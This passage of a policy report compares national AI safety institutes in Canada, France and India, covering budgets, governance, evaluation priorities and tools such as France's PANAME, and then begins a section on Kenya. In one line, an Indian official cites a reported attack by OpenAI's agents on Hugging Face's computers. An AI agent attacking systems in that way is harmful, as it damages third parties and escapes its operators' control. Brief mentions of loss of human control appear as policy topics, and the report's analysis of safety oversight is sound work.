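The institute's budget is tiny next to what companies spend on AI. Lowey compared CIFAR's C$27 million with Amazon's expected capital spending of about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, most of it for AI. Régis agreed that the gap was a challenge without easy solutions, and argued that it would grow if governments stopped paying for independent research. On computing power, Papernot said the C$2 billion in the 2024 budget was "really just keeping us afloat".

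To make testing cheaper for the public, Papernot suggested that cryptographic techniques could shift the cost of showing that a system has a particular property from the regulator to the system's developer. This would help a small institute more than a large one, but only if developers cooperated.

The comparison with Amazon is also a little unfair, because testing a model costs far less than building the data centres that train it. It is fairer to compare the institute's spending with its own budget. Spread evenly, C$27 million over five years is C$5.4 million a year, and the project awards of 2025 came to less than half of that. CIFAR announced more than C$1 million of further awards in March 2026. The slow start is not scandalous, because new grant programmes usually begin slowly and these totals exclude the staff scientists and the contribution to Britain's fund.

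Opposition politicians had a different complaint in June 2026. Melissa Lantsman, co-deputy leader of the Conservatives, said that Canadians expected "real answers on safety". Avi Lewis, who leads the New Democrats, called the strategy "light on the right guardrails". The Cultural Policy Hub, at OCAD University in Toronto, noted that the strategy has no timetable for legislation and doesn't mention liability laws, which could make companies pay for harm that their systems cause. The government has, however, promised new privacy and online safety laws, and a certification scheme to help people identify trustworthy AI products. This criticism is about the laws that would give the institute's findings some force, rather than how the institute does its job.

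The CIFAR programme's choice of risks is more debatable. It decided to begin with known and emerging harms such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy breaches and discrimination, and to leave the possibility of AI threatening human survival for later. This seems inconsistent with the launch release, in which Bengio called for "robust safety guarantees" for frontier models. Privacy commissioners, election agencies and courts already deal with many of these harms, but hardly any public body in Canada was working on the loss of control over AI.

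CIFAR had answers to this. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy there, told Hemmadi that bias and disinformation needed urgent work but that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks. The programme also took its first priorities from the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio leads (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*), so it hadn't simply picked comfortable subjects. Industry also wanted a practical focus. Melika Carroll of Cohere argued that startups would be more likely to submit to tests of things their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias.

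The institute has since widened its scope. Its website now lists systems that may "hinder human oversight" among the risks it studies, the National Research Council is working on agents, and the British fund focuses on keeping advanced systems under control. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in early 2025, although the most publicized CIFAR projects are still about disinformation, companion chatbots and the reliability of existing models.

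### Britain's example and Canada's researchers

A promise made at Bletchley is a more plausible reason for Canada's decision to copy the early institutes than their results or the Seoul Statement. Brooks, writing for CIFAR, called investment in AI safety "a central tenet of the Bletchley Declaration", the text that governments had adopted there. Canada committed the money five months after Britain and the United States announced their institutes, so it could hardly have learned much from their results. The Seoul Statement came a month after the budget, too late to have influenced it.

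The briefing note is unusually good evidence of the official reasons because it prepares the minister to explain why the government created the institute. The suggested answer is that AI is advancing rapidly, its risks need study, and safety is critical to public trust. Champagne had made a similar case at the launch, adding that trust would encourage businesses to adopt AI and so raise productivity. Neither the suggested answer nor Champagne's argument mentions anything that had gone well or badly in Britain. A short briefing might omit such lessons, but this one does include a description of the institute as a "pioneering member" of the network.

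The design also shows little learning from other countries. Canada departed from the British model, but the reason it gave was its own supply of researchers, not Britain's experience. One British problem was already visible by then. Eight major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute check their products before launch, but Hemmadi reported that it had since had trouble getting access. A government that had studied this problem might have negotiated access in advance or openly decided to do without it, but Canada opened its institute without settling the question. The closest thing to a lesson from abroad is Papernot's remark in 2025 that other countries' institutes were paying less attention to mitigating risks, a subject that a federal advisory group had taken up.

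The alternative explanation, that Canada was simply funding a field in which it was already strong, fits the structure very well but doesn't explain the office, the name or the seat in the network. The national AI strategy was six years old when Britain announced its institute, and the new money went largely to the same organisations. The later investment in LawZero fits the same pattern. But if the government had wanted only to fund safety research, it could have given CIFAR a larger grant in 2024. The figures in the launch release are also about AI research in general, and a country can have many excellent AI researchers without leading in the study of AI safety.

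Most likely, the British and American announcements gave Canada the idea of an institute and a reason to act that year, and Canada's existing research programme determined what the institute would be like. Canada was probably partly copying the other two countries when it decided to create an institute, but if it had only wanted to belong to the network, it could have joined for much less than C$50 million.

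Canada seems to have begun learning from Britain in earnest only after the decision was made. The two countries renewed their partnership in London on 13 October 2026. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), a statement from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, sets out three areas of work. The governments will develop compatible security standards, share more information, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they bring and how to evaluate them. The intelligence channels could matter most for the Canadian office, because it could learn through them about dangerous capabilities that a company or the British institute wouldn't disclose in public.

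The statement pairs Canada's "AI research strengths" with Britain's "expertise in AI testing and evaluation", so after two years both governments still regarded testing as Britain's part of the partnership. The 2024 agreement already provided for staff exchanges between the institutes, which are probably the quickest way to pass on practical knowledge of how to test a model. In the new agreement, the two governments are "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations". The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced it in the same words on the British side.

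## How does France run an institute with no legal body of its own?

France's national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, known by its French initials as INESIA, has no legal existence and apparently no budget of its own. Four existing public bodies work together on testing AI under its name, and two government departments steer them.

### Ten days before the summit

Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the opening of the Paris AI summit, which France co-chaired with India. According to Indiplomacy, which credits the French foreign ministry for its account, she said the institute would help people to "use AI in confidence".

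Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) gives the economy ministry's two reasons for creating INESIA. The domestic reason was that AI was spreading into medicine, education, industry and information, and the state needed tools to make sure it was secure. The international reason was that INESIA would let France "play a full role in the international network of AI Safety Institutes", which France had joined the previous November without a named institute. The announcement also invoked the priorities of the Seoul Declaration. Neither reason refers to anything the British or American institutes had found or got wrong.

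### What the four bodies could already do

The national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, had the longest record. According to LNE (2025), it had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of robots and of systems that process language or images.

The figure is impressive, but much of LNE's record probably predates ChatGPT. A typical question for a laboratory specialising in metrology, the science of measurement, is how often a speech recogniser gets a word wrong, and whether a second laboratory would get the same number. The early institutes were asking whether a general-purpose model could help somebody break into a network or make a weapon. Testing for that takes knowledge of hacking or biology that a metrology laboratory may not have. LNE did know how to design a test that gives a meaningful score, which is harder than it sounds.

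Inria, the national research institute for computer science, had coordinated the research side of France's AI strategy since 2018. Since 2020 its RegalIA project had built tools for working out how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Investigators of these platforms often see only an algorithm's inputs and outputs, like someone testing an AI model without access to its internals. Inria did some of this work with PEReN, a unit in the economy ministry that gives regulators technical expertise on digital platforms.

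The fourth member is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. It published recommendations for securing generative AI systems on 29 April 2024, three weeks before the Seoul summit, according to Campus Cyber's *Guide d’implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2026). The recommendations cover how to protect an AI system from attackers. Testing whether the system could itself carry out attacks is a different job, though ANSSI had staff well suited to learn it.

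Fabien Le Voyer, who directed Inria's AI programme, said in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that Inria had had separate agreements with the other three bodies for several years. They had been working on evaluation and risks for "over a year" before the launch. France therefore had staff, methods and some cooperation before it had an institute.

### Steering without a legal person

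INESIA has no legal personality, as Le Voyer explained, so it can't sign a contract, employ anybody or own a computer. Its researchers and engineers therefore work for ANSSI, Inria, LNE or PEReN. A company that wanted to lend it an unreleased model would have to make the agreement with one of those bodies or another part of the state.

This arrangement meant the government didn't need a building or a recruitment campaign to set up INESIA, and the experts could carry on with what they were doing. But a later government could let INESIA lapse just as easily, and it is often hard to tell which of its members' work belongs to it.

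The two departments in charge are the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister, and the directorate general for enterprise (DGE), which handles industrial policy within the economy ministry. The SGDSN wants to protect the country from AI, while the DGE mostly wants French companies to build and use more of it. These aims are compatible as long as testing makes customers trust AI, but they would conflict if a test showed that a promising French model was dangerous.

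The steering is also probably firmer for some members than for others. ANSSI already belonged to the SGDSN, and PEReN is in the same ministry as the DGE, while Inria and LNE have their own management and plenty of other work. LNE's announcement of its role in INESIA also directs readers to its services for meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act. A testing laboratory can properly sell tests, but LNE is also helping the state decide what a good test is.

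### What does "sécurité" cover?

INESIA's name doesn't settle whether the government had safety or security in mind. The government chose the word "sécurité", which can mean protection from accidents, as in *sécurité routière* (road safety), or from enemies, as in *sécurité nationale*. French also has the word "sûreté", and *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, used it for the British, American and Singaporean institutes. French officials still use "sécurité" for both meanings. The Élysée's declaration, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026), has only "sécurité" in its French title, while the English version is called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

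INESIA's work gives a better idea. It has four lines of evaluation, which ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* set out in December 2026:

- cybersecurity, where the researchers measure how far a model can contribute to an attack on an information system;
- AI agents, for which ANSSI gives exactly the same description, presumably by mistake;
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, where they measure how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry a model shares;
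- manipulation of information, where they measure how a model positions itself towards narratives in public debate.

All of this serves to adapt the state's response to the risks AI poses to national security. Most of the list resembles the British institute's first plans, but it has no equivalent of the British category for loss of human control. The work on agents may touch on that risk.

### Three missions and one regulation

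INESIA's official missions are broader than those four lines of work. LNE lists the missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Le Voyer saw the link with regulation as the "major difference" between INESIA and its counterparts abroad, because France would be working under the AI Act.

He was referring mainly to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to sort job applications. These systems need risk management, suitable data, records, transparency, human oversight, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" and no method for measuring it. INESIA was to supply metrics, methods and test protocols for all of these articles and every kind of system they cover, not just generative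 or advanced ones.

The evaluation mission fits this well. A hospital buying software to read scans needs to know how often the software misses a tumour, and LNE has worked on such questions for 15 years. The regulatory mission is largely the same work, with the results passed on to the officials who have to apply the law.

Securing advanced models fits less well. The Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models are in other articles, which the EU's AI Office enforces. A French institute can only test such a model for the French government's purposes and send the results to Brussels. The EU also has its own testers. In September 2026 its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was examining Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after getting access late, according to *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5 et GPT‑6* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026).

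Despite this, INESIA seems to have shifted its focus towards the advanced models. In early 2025 Le Voyer stressed that the institute would not deal only with security. By December 2026 national security was the stated purpose of all four lines of evaluation, and only one sentence covered the AI Act. The difference is partly due to the sources, since Le Voyer ran a research programme and ANSSI is a security agency. But frontier models had also become far better at hacking by then, which would have given a government that noticed good reason to change its priorities.

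### Money and staff

No budget or headcount for INESIA seems to be public, partly because it has no legal body of its own, so its members pay for the work and employ the people who do it. LNE mentions support from France 2030, the state's large investment plan, but gives no amount.

The closest available figure is €13.5 million, for a research programme that Inria launched in September 2026 on evaluating the security and reliability of AI systems. The money comes under France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). LaLIST's short notice doesn't mention INESIA, but this is very probably the programme Le Voyer described in early 2025. Le Voyer said then that one of INESIA's missions was to consolidate an Inria-led research programme that would involve the whole French scientific community in evaluating AI. If it is the same programme, it took nearly 20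 months to start.

Delays of this kind were common in French AI policy. The state planned to spend €1.1 billion on the second phase of its AI strategy between 2023 and 2025, a third less than it had first announced. It had paid out only 35% of this by the end of June 2025, because most of the schemes started slowly, according to the national auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025). INESIA's slow start is therefore only weak evidence that the government wasn't serious about it.

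### What has INESIA produced?

Around the time of the Paris summit, INESIA's members were working on AI testing. Indiplomacy reported that France supplied datasets for testing cybersecurity to the network's joint testing exercise, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led. Inria was preparing a public ranking of AI models by how well they work in French, with LNE, the AI company Hugging Face and others. Some of the test questions came from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam.

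ANSSI also presented a paper on the cyber risks to AI systems, with 19 international partners. It shows how hard it is to say what INESIA has done. Le Voyer counted a report on this subject among Inria's contributions "through" INESIA, but ANSSI's press release credits Inria, LNE and PEReN separately, alongside the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency, which don't belong to INESIA. ANSSI presented the paper only a week after INESIA's launch, so most of the work must have been done earlier.

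INESIA published its first work, a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity, on 7 December 2026, 22 months after the launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). It presented its four lines of work the same day at a conference it held on evaluation and security. The report, by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN, starts from the observation that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and carry out complex technical tasks, which could also help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly. These abilities were well known by the end of 2026, but a state still needs its own people to measure them, if only to judge what companies and allies tell it.

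LNE, which had carried out 1,500 evaluations, is not credited as an author of INESIA's first big publication. This suggests that its older skills were less relevant to frontier models than the launch implied. Cybersecurity is the only one of the four areas for which ANSSI announced a report. There may be a good reason for not publishing reports on biology and chemistry, since a detailed account of what models know about weapons would help people who want to make them.

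A second product, PANAME, came out that day. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, describes it as a free, open-source software library that checks whether an AI model has retained personal data from its training. Companies could use it right away. Three of INESIA's four members (Inria, ANSSI and PEReN) built it with an outside partner, the data protection authority CNIL. Lausson credits each organisation individually.

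In 2027, INESIA plans to improve evaluation methods, work more on diagnosing incidents, build closer ties with other French evaluators and increase technical cooperation with the network. It also wants "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, which involve attacking a model to find its weaknesses. This goal is sensible, but it implies that France still relies on foreigners for some of this work.

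### The authority that France didn't create

INESIA is weaker than what French critics had asked for. In January 2024 the Commission supérieure du numérique et des postes, an advisory body that includes members of both houses of parliament, recommended an independent national authority for AI (CSNP, 2024). Two government departments steer INESIA, so it is not independent, and it has no powers of its own.

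Institut Montaigne also wanted an authority, but proposed creating it in two steps. France would first set up an evaluation centre in 2024, preferably by bringing together existing bodies, and the centre would prepare the way for the authority. INESIA looks a lot like that centre, though it came slightly late. Nearly two years on, France has not created the authority.

The closest the government has come to replying is to insist that INESIA required no new structure. That explains why INESIA was cheap, but doesn't answer the point about independence. Independence matters most for the DGE, which would have to accept awkward findings about companies whose growth it promotes. A British-style institute inside a ministry has a similar problem, so the French arrangement isn't unusually bad in this respect.

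It is also unclear whether INESIA, which groups four bodies under two departments, makes the governance of French AI policy simpler. The Cour des comptes found that this governance had "remained complex", though it acknowledged several cases of successful coordination. It was judging the whole strategy, of which INESIA is a small part.

### Coordination, or a name for the summit?

On a generous reading, France saw that it already had people who could evaluate AI and only needed to coordinate them. The record supports much of this. The four bodies had relevant skills, and they had already worked together before the institute was named. Even earlier, in April 2023, Institut Montaigne had recommended something of this kind in France, seven months before Britain and the United States announced their institutes.

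The four bodies were already coordinating before INESIA was created. They had agreements and more than a year of joint work, and PANAME suggests that they can still build things together without using INESIA's name. A common strategy and the attention of the prime minister's security staff may well have helped them, but neither required the word "institute", a ministerial launch, or being listed alongside Britain and the United States.

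On the less generous reading, France needed a name to put forward at its own summit. The date fits this reading closely, as does the ministry's talk of playing a "full role" in the network. *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a government document, described INESIA as "a first in Europe", although Britain had had an institute for over a year and the EU had its AI Office. That is true only if it means the first national institute in an EU member state. Even Institut Montaigne had by then changed its argument. In a later paper, it complained that France was "now behind" three countries that had institutes, which is a reason to want one regardless of how good theirs were.

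However, a summit deadline can affect the timing of a serious project as well as an empty one. If INESIA had been only for show, the SGDSN could have dropped it in March 2025, but INESIA's members were still measuring what models know about chemistry at the end of 2026. The four bodies' earlier joint work is weaker evidence of a serious project than it looks, because France learned at Bletchley in November 2023 that it would host a summit, and they may have begun working together partly to prepare for it.

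France probably had an institute to announce in January 2025 because of the summit and the network, and the institute took the form it did because of the existing agencies. Neither reason involves learning from the early institutes. Le Voyer stressed only one difference from them, which came from European law, and he didn't mention any lesson from Britain's first year.

France still wanted international standing after its institute began doing substantive work. Boursorama's report on the December 2026 conference described France as far behind the United States and China in building models, and as trying to gain influence in AI security through its institute's expertise. To gain that influence, France has to produce tests that other countries respect, so its wish for standing may have become a reason to do the work properly.

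## What is India's hub-and-spoke institute, and how does it relate to the others?

India announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, the day before France announced INESIA and eleven days before the Paris summit. INESIA was backed by four working agencies, while India's institute had eight research projects, most at universities, and a plan to connect them. The Indian government had not formally established the institute by October 2026, and India remains outside the network.

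### A consultation and an unanswered question

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued for an Indian institute in August 2024. India had signed the Bletchley Declaration and joined the ministerial statement in Seoul, and the think tank argued that an institute would keep it involved in these conversations, including at the coming summit in France. This was an argument for belonging to the international group, although it came from outside the government. The article also made a practical argument, that an institute could support the safety tools India was already developing.

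Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* summarised early reports that the institute would develop standards, identify risks and build evaluation toolkits that Indian companies could use. Its powers were still undecided. On 20 December 2024, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether it would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members.

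*Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, is a written reply by Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for information technology. It doesn't explain what India's institute is, and it doesn't mention any institute abroad. Most of it covers other subjects, including India's place in a Stanford ranking of AI nations and a list of 27 planned data labs. Only the last paragraph deals with the institute. In it, Prasada reported that the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's framework, scope and "operational model", but he didn't mention what they had recommended.

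Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, a legal commentary, is more informative about what interested parties wanted. Some participants in the discussion it describes warned against adopting Western approaches to AI safety without adapting them to India. They agreed that the institute should not have regulatory powers like those of the EU's AI Office. They had therefore considered a foreign model and rejected part of it, apparently because of the powers the office had rather than how it had used them.

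Six weeks after Prasada's reply, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, announced the institute.

### The hub and its spokes

The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. The mission has seven pillars: computing power, skills, finance for startups, Indian AI models, datasets, applications, and "Safe and Trusted AI". The institute comes under the last. The official announcement, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), describes the mission as incubating the institute, so it began as part of the programme rather than as a separate agency.

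The spokes are universities, research bodies, startups and companies. The mission picks themes, invites organisations to apply, and selects some to carry out projects under the Safe and Trusted pillar. They are supposed to use Indian datasets and account for the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity.

The hub-and-spoke design is a sensible way to use researchers who already have jobs, much like Canada's grant programme. But a university with a grant to study bias has no duty to set that work aside when a dangerous new model appears. For the institute to do more than fund research, someone at the hub has to decide what needs testing, get access to the model and find a spoke that can do the work.

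### The first eight projects

The mission had already chosen eight projects by the time Prasada answered O'Brien, so they are older than the institute:

- machine unlearning in generative models, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur;
- synthetic data and other methods for reducing bias, at IIT Roorkee;
- reducing bias in health care systems, at the National Institute of Technology Raipur;
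- explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security, at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune and the company Mindgraph Technology;
- privacy-preserving machine learning, at IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government body;
- tools for assessing the fairness of AI models, at IIIT Delhi and the same government body;
- ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms, at Civic Data Labs;
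- Track-LLM, a framework for testing the governance of large language models, at Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, and the Telecommunication Engineering Center.

The Jodhpur project is about machine unlearning, which tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a particular file, such as somebody's medical records or instructions for making a poison, and otherwise works as before. Deleting the file from the training data after training doesn't help, because what the model learned from it is spread across billions of numerical weights. Training a new model without the file would solve the problem, but it would be enormously expensive.

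It is hard to tell whether a model has forgotten a file. The ideal test would compare it with a model that never saw the file, but training one is too expensive. Researchers instead try to recover the material by rephrasing their questions or training the model a little more. Sometimes the material comes back, which means the model still retained it. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council (2025), a think tank in Washington, called the Jodhpur project a "unique contribution" to this field. It is also one of the Indian projects closest to British concerns, since the same methods could remove knowledge useful for making weapons.

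ParakhAI is further from them. It is an open-source toolkit for "participatory" auditing, named after a Hindi word for testing or assaying. An ordinary audit of an algorithm compares its decisions with the right ones and checks whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The auditor has to choose the groups and decide what counts as a mistake. In a participatory audit, people affected by the system help make those choices. If software checked welfare claims, for example, an engineer might correctly compare error rates for men and women but miss the main problem. Claimants might know that the problem was with names that officials spell in several ways.

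When the institute was announced, the mission also invited applications for a second round of projects on watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. The total number of projects had reached 13 by late 2025, when Ray wrote, and was unchanged in October 2026.

### What exists in December 2026

Government publications from early 2026 disagree on whether the institute exists. PIB's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a background paper from the government's press office, said in February that India was still "establishing" it. In March, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already working, with eight projects under way and others under evaluation. The magazine's description probably came from an older text, because the press office had already counted 13 projects.

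IndiaAI's job advertisement *Director* (2026) invited applications by 2 June 2026 to lead the institute on a contract. The director's duties would include the "finalisation of its scope of work", recruiting researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and making the hub-and-spoke model operational. So sixteen months after it was announced, the institute had no settled scope and still needed a team. No appointment seems to have followed.

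The institute's legal position was still unclear in October, twenty months after Vaishnaw's announcement. Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that month that it would add to its 13 projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article from the same month, still treated India as having no such institute.

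The institute has no published budget of its own, and the mission has had much less money than the government planned. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts the mission's five-year allocation at 103 billion rupees, about US$1.2 billion. The mission spent 0.19 billion in its first financial year. The government cut the second year's budget from 20 billion to 8 billion, then budgeted 10 billion for the third. If the mission spends all of that, it will have used about 18% of its allocation after three of its five years. The institute's delay therefore partly reflects delays across the mission, and is only weak evidence that ministers were indifferent to safety in particular.

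The institute also does not appear to have published a tool or an evaluation under its own name. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the event where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". This may be slightly too harsh, because in August 2026 a research group at IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform for testing AI systems in Indian languages, accents and dialects. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) includes safety among the subjects the platform covers. But its makers built it without a national institute, which strengthens the complaint against the government.

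MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, place the institute alongside a new AI Governance Group. According to PIB's summary of the guidelines, the institute should do research, draft standards, develop tests and benchmarks, work with standards bodies, and advise regulators and industry. The guidelines also recommend giving it "adequate resources", which suggests that it didn't have them nine months after Vaishnaw announced it.

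A few months before the Delhi summit of February 2026, Ray found the institute "notably absent" from the plans. Safe and trusted AI was one of the summit's seven themes, but the press office's account of that theme mentions the institute in only two short items, neither of which describes any work it had done. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute at the National University of Singapore, concluded that India had tried to move the global discussion from a "narrow 'AI safety' lens" towards developing and using AI. The final declaration, which representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed, contains voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

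### Outside the network

Neither the Indian government nor the network seems to have given a reason for India's absence.

France, Kenya and Australia joined without a named institute, so India's lack of a working one does little to explain its absence from the group. India could have sent officials from the IndiaAI Mission. Kenya also hadn't signed the Seoul Statement, so India's absence from that text doesn't explain much either. India may not have been invited, or the members may have preferred to keep the group small.

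India may prefer to discuss AI safety at the United Nations. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said that the global dialogue on governing AI must take place at the UN, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that developing countries couldn't take part meaningfully until they had closed large gaps in capacity. India can speak as a leader of many developing countries at the UN, but it would be one of two in a group of ten.

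The Delhi summit took the same approach. Its programme included the launch of a research network on AI safety for the Global South, meaning the world's developing countries. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, opened the session. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports her argument that AI is spreading quickly into critical services in these countries, where institutions are weak, while their organisations remain underrepresented in safety work. The network can't replace the group of governments that India stayed out of, because it isn't an intergovernmental body, but it does give Indian researchers a group of their own.

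A preference for the UN only partly explains India's absence. Governments can work through the UN and a smaller technical group at the same time, as Britain and France do. India is also willing to join international networks. In September 2025 it joined one for regulators of AI in health care, according to PIB's *Fair, Secure and Efficient AI-driven Solutions in Health Sectors Solidifies India's Position* (2025).

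Staying out also has a drawback by India's own standards. Shrivastava complained in October that China and the United States shouldn't settle the rules for AI safety between themselves. But according to the AI Security Institute, the network had completed its first guidance for independent evaluators in July, without an Indian member. If that guidance becomes the normal way to test a model, India will have had no vote on it. The Hindustan Times article similarly warned that others would define AI safety for the developing world and India would "inherit their answers".

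### Frontier models or local harms?

Indians who want an institute disagree about what it should test. One group wants it to focus on languages, bias and the harms that people in India already suffer. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that industry experts wanted a framework distinct from the American and European ones, with deepfakes and cyberattacks among its main concerns. Aneja argued in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (2026) that India's opportunity is to make AI useful to ordinary people rather than to be first to build the most advanced model, and that this requires measuring how AI affects them.

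Ray uses advice for farmers as an example of what such measurement might reveal. A model that predicts the weather or recommends a crop can be accurate on average and still fail in an unusual year. If it gives a wrong forecast with high confidence, a farmer with one small field may lose the season's income. A less confident forecast would have done less damage. Average error, the usual score for such a system, does not show this risk. The Indian government already runs a chatbot that answers more than 20,000 questions a day from farmers about a payment scheme, in 11 languages. Foreign institutes are unlikely to test that chatbot for India.

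The argument for addressing frontier AI is that Indian banks, hospitals and ministries can be harmed by a model somebody else built, either through an attack or by losing access to a model they rely on. Business Standard's column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) called frontier AI a systemic risk and urged India to build stronger evaluation and oversight. In September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that incidents with AI agents had revived the debate on independent testing. Shrivastava, too, cited Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's computers as reasons for proper guardrails.

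An Indian institute could do little of what Britain's does without access to unreleased models, and it has less to offer companies in return for that access. Local work is therefore the better place to start, but it doesn't rule out testing frontier models. Checking whether a frontier model's safeguards hold in Tamil or Bhojpuri is useful to everyone, including the companies. The director's duties are broad enough for both kinds of work, since they cover evaluating and attacking AI systems "developed and deployed in India". The 13 projects lean heavily towards local harms and general research.

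### Would an institute deter investors?

The Indian government has a lot of investment to lose. In February 2026 its press office listed commitments of 1.5 trillion rupees from Microsoft, 2.9 trillion from Amazon and 1.25 trillion from Google, together about 55 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year allocation. Ministers and officials repeatedly say that rules must not stifle innovation. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said so again in July 2026, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

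But this worry is more about regulation than testing. The Carnegie Endowment expected companies to support an institute, because public expertise in testing could "counteract burdensome regulation" and make it easier to sell Indian products abroad. Participants in the Mondaq discussion agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers, which removes most of the remaining worry. However, the big commitments don't prove that investors are relaxed about a safety institute, since this one hasn't yet been able to impose burdens on anyone.

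The worry could return if India passed binding rules and the institute's tests helped to enforce them. Some experts Rediff cites wanted a mix of voluntary and binding measures. Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, but the ministry hadn't done so by 6 December, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

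### An institute among the processors

Vaishnaw announced the institute as one of four AI initiatives. Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists the others as more than 18,000 graphics processors for AI companies and researchers to use, a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, and a set of AI applications that the government would fund. These three are plainly industrial policy, in which a government uses public money to build up an industry.

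The mission's computing and model-building work also moved faster than the institute, which was part of the same announcement. By February 2026 the mission offered more than 38,000 processors at subsidised prices. It chose a dozen organisations to build models and covers their computing costs, plus another 25% for expenses such as data and staff, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO*. In November 2026 the government launched Chariot-1, a family of models that an Indian company had developed under the mission, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The institute had still not been formally constituted.

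Industrial policy explains why the institute belongs to the mission and why its projects favour tools that Indian developers could use. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the mission would both fund Indian models and house the people who test them. A finding that one of these models was unsafe would reflect badly on the mission.

It doesn't explain why India wanted an institute. The Safe and Trusted pillar was ten months old and had already chosen its projects, and the mission could have gone on funding them without a new name. India took the name from Britain and the United States, just before a summit it would co-chair with France. This looks much more like emulation than learning. The government published no account of what the early institutes had got wrong, though the warning against Western approaches could have led to a thoughtful redesign. Krishnan's remarks about studying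 American and European approaches came in 2026 and were about regulation.

Even so, emulation in the usual sense doesn't fit India well, because the easiest way to be seen with Britain and the United States was to join their network, and India didn't. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of the technology industry, describes India's diplomacy better, as a "steady pursuit of economic and diplomatic leadership" that included the Delhi summit. An institute in name was useful for that purpose in January 2025, whether or not it had any staff.

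## What does Kenya's membership of the network rest on?

Unlike India, Kenya joined the network at its founding in November 2024, as the only African member, though it had never announced an institute. Its membership rests on a presidential envoy and a small team that works under the name "Kenya AISI" (AI safety institute), and probably also on the other founders' wish to include an African country.

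### An invitation that nobody explained

Kenya hadn't signed the Seoul Statement. According to CSIS, the American hosts still announced in September 2024 that it would be the network's final member at that stage, instead of Germany or Italy, which had both signed.

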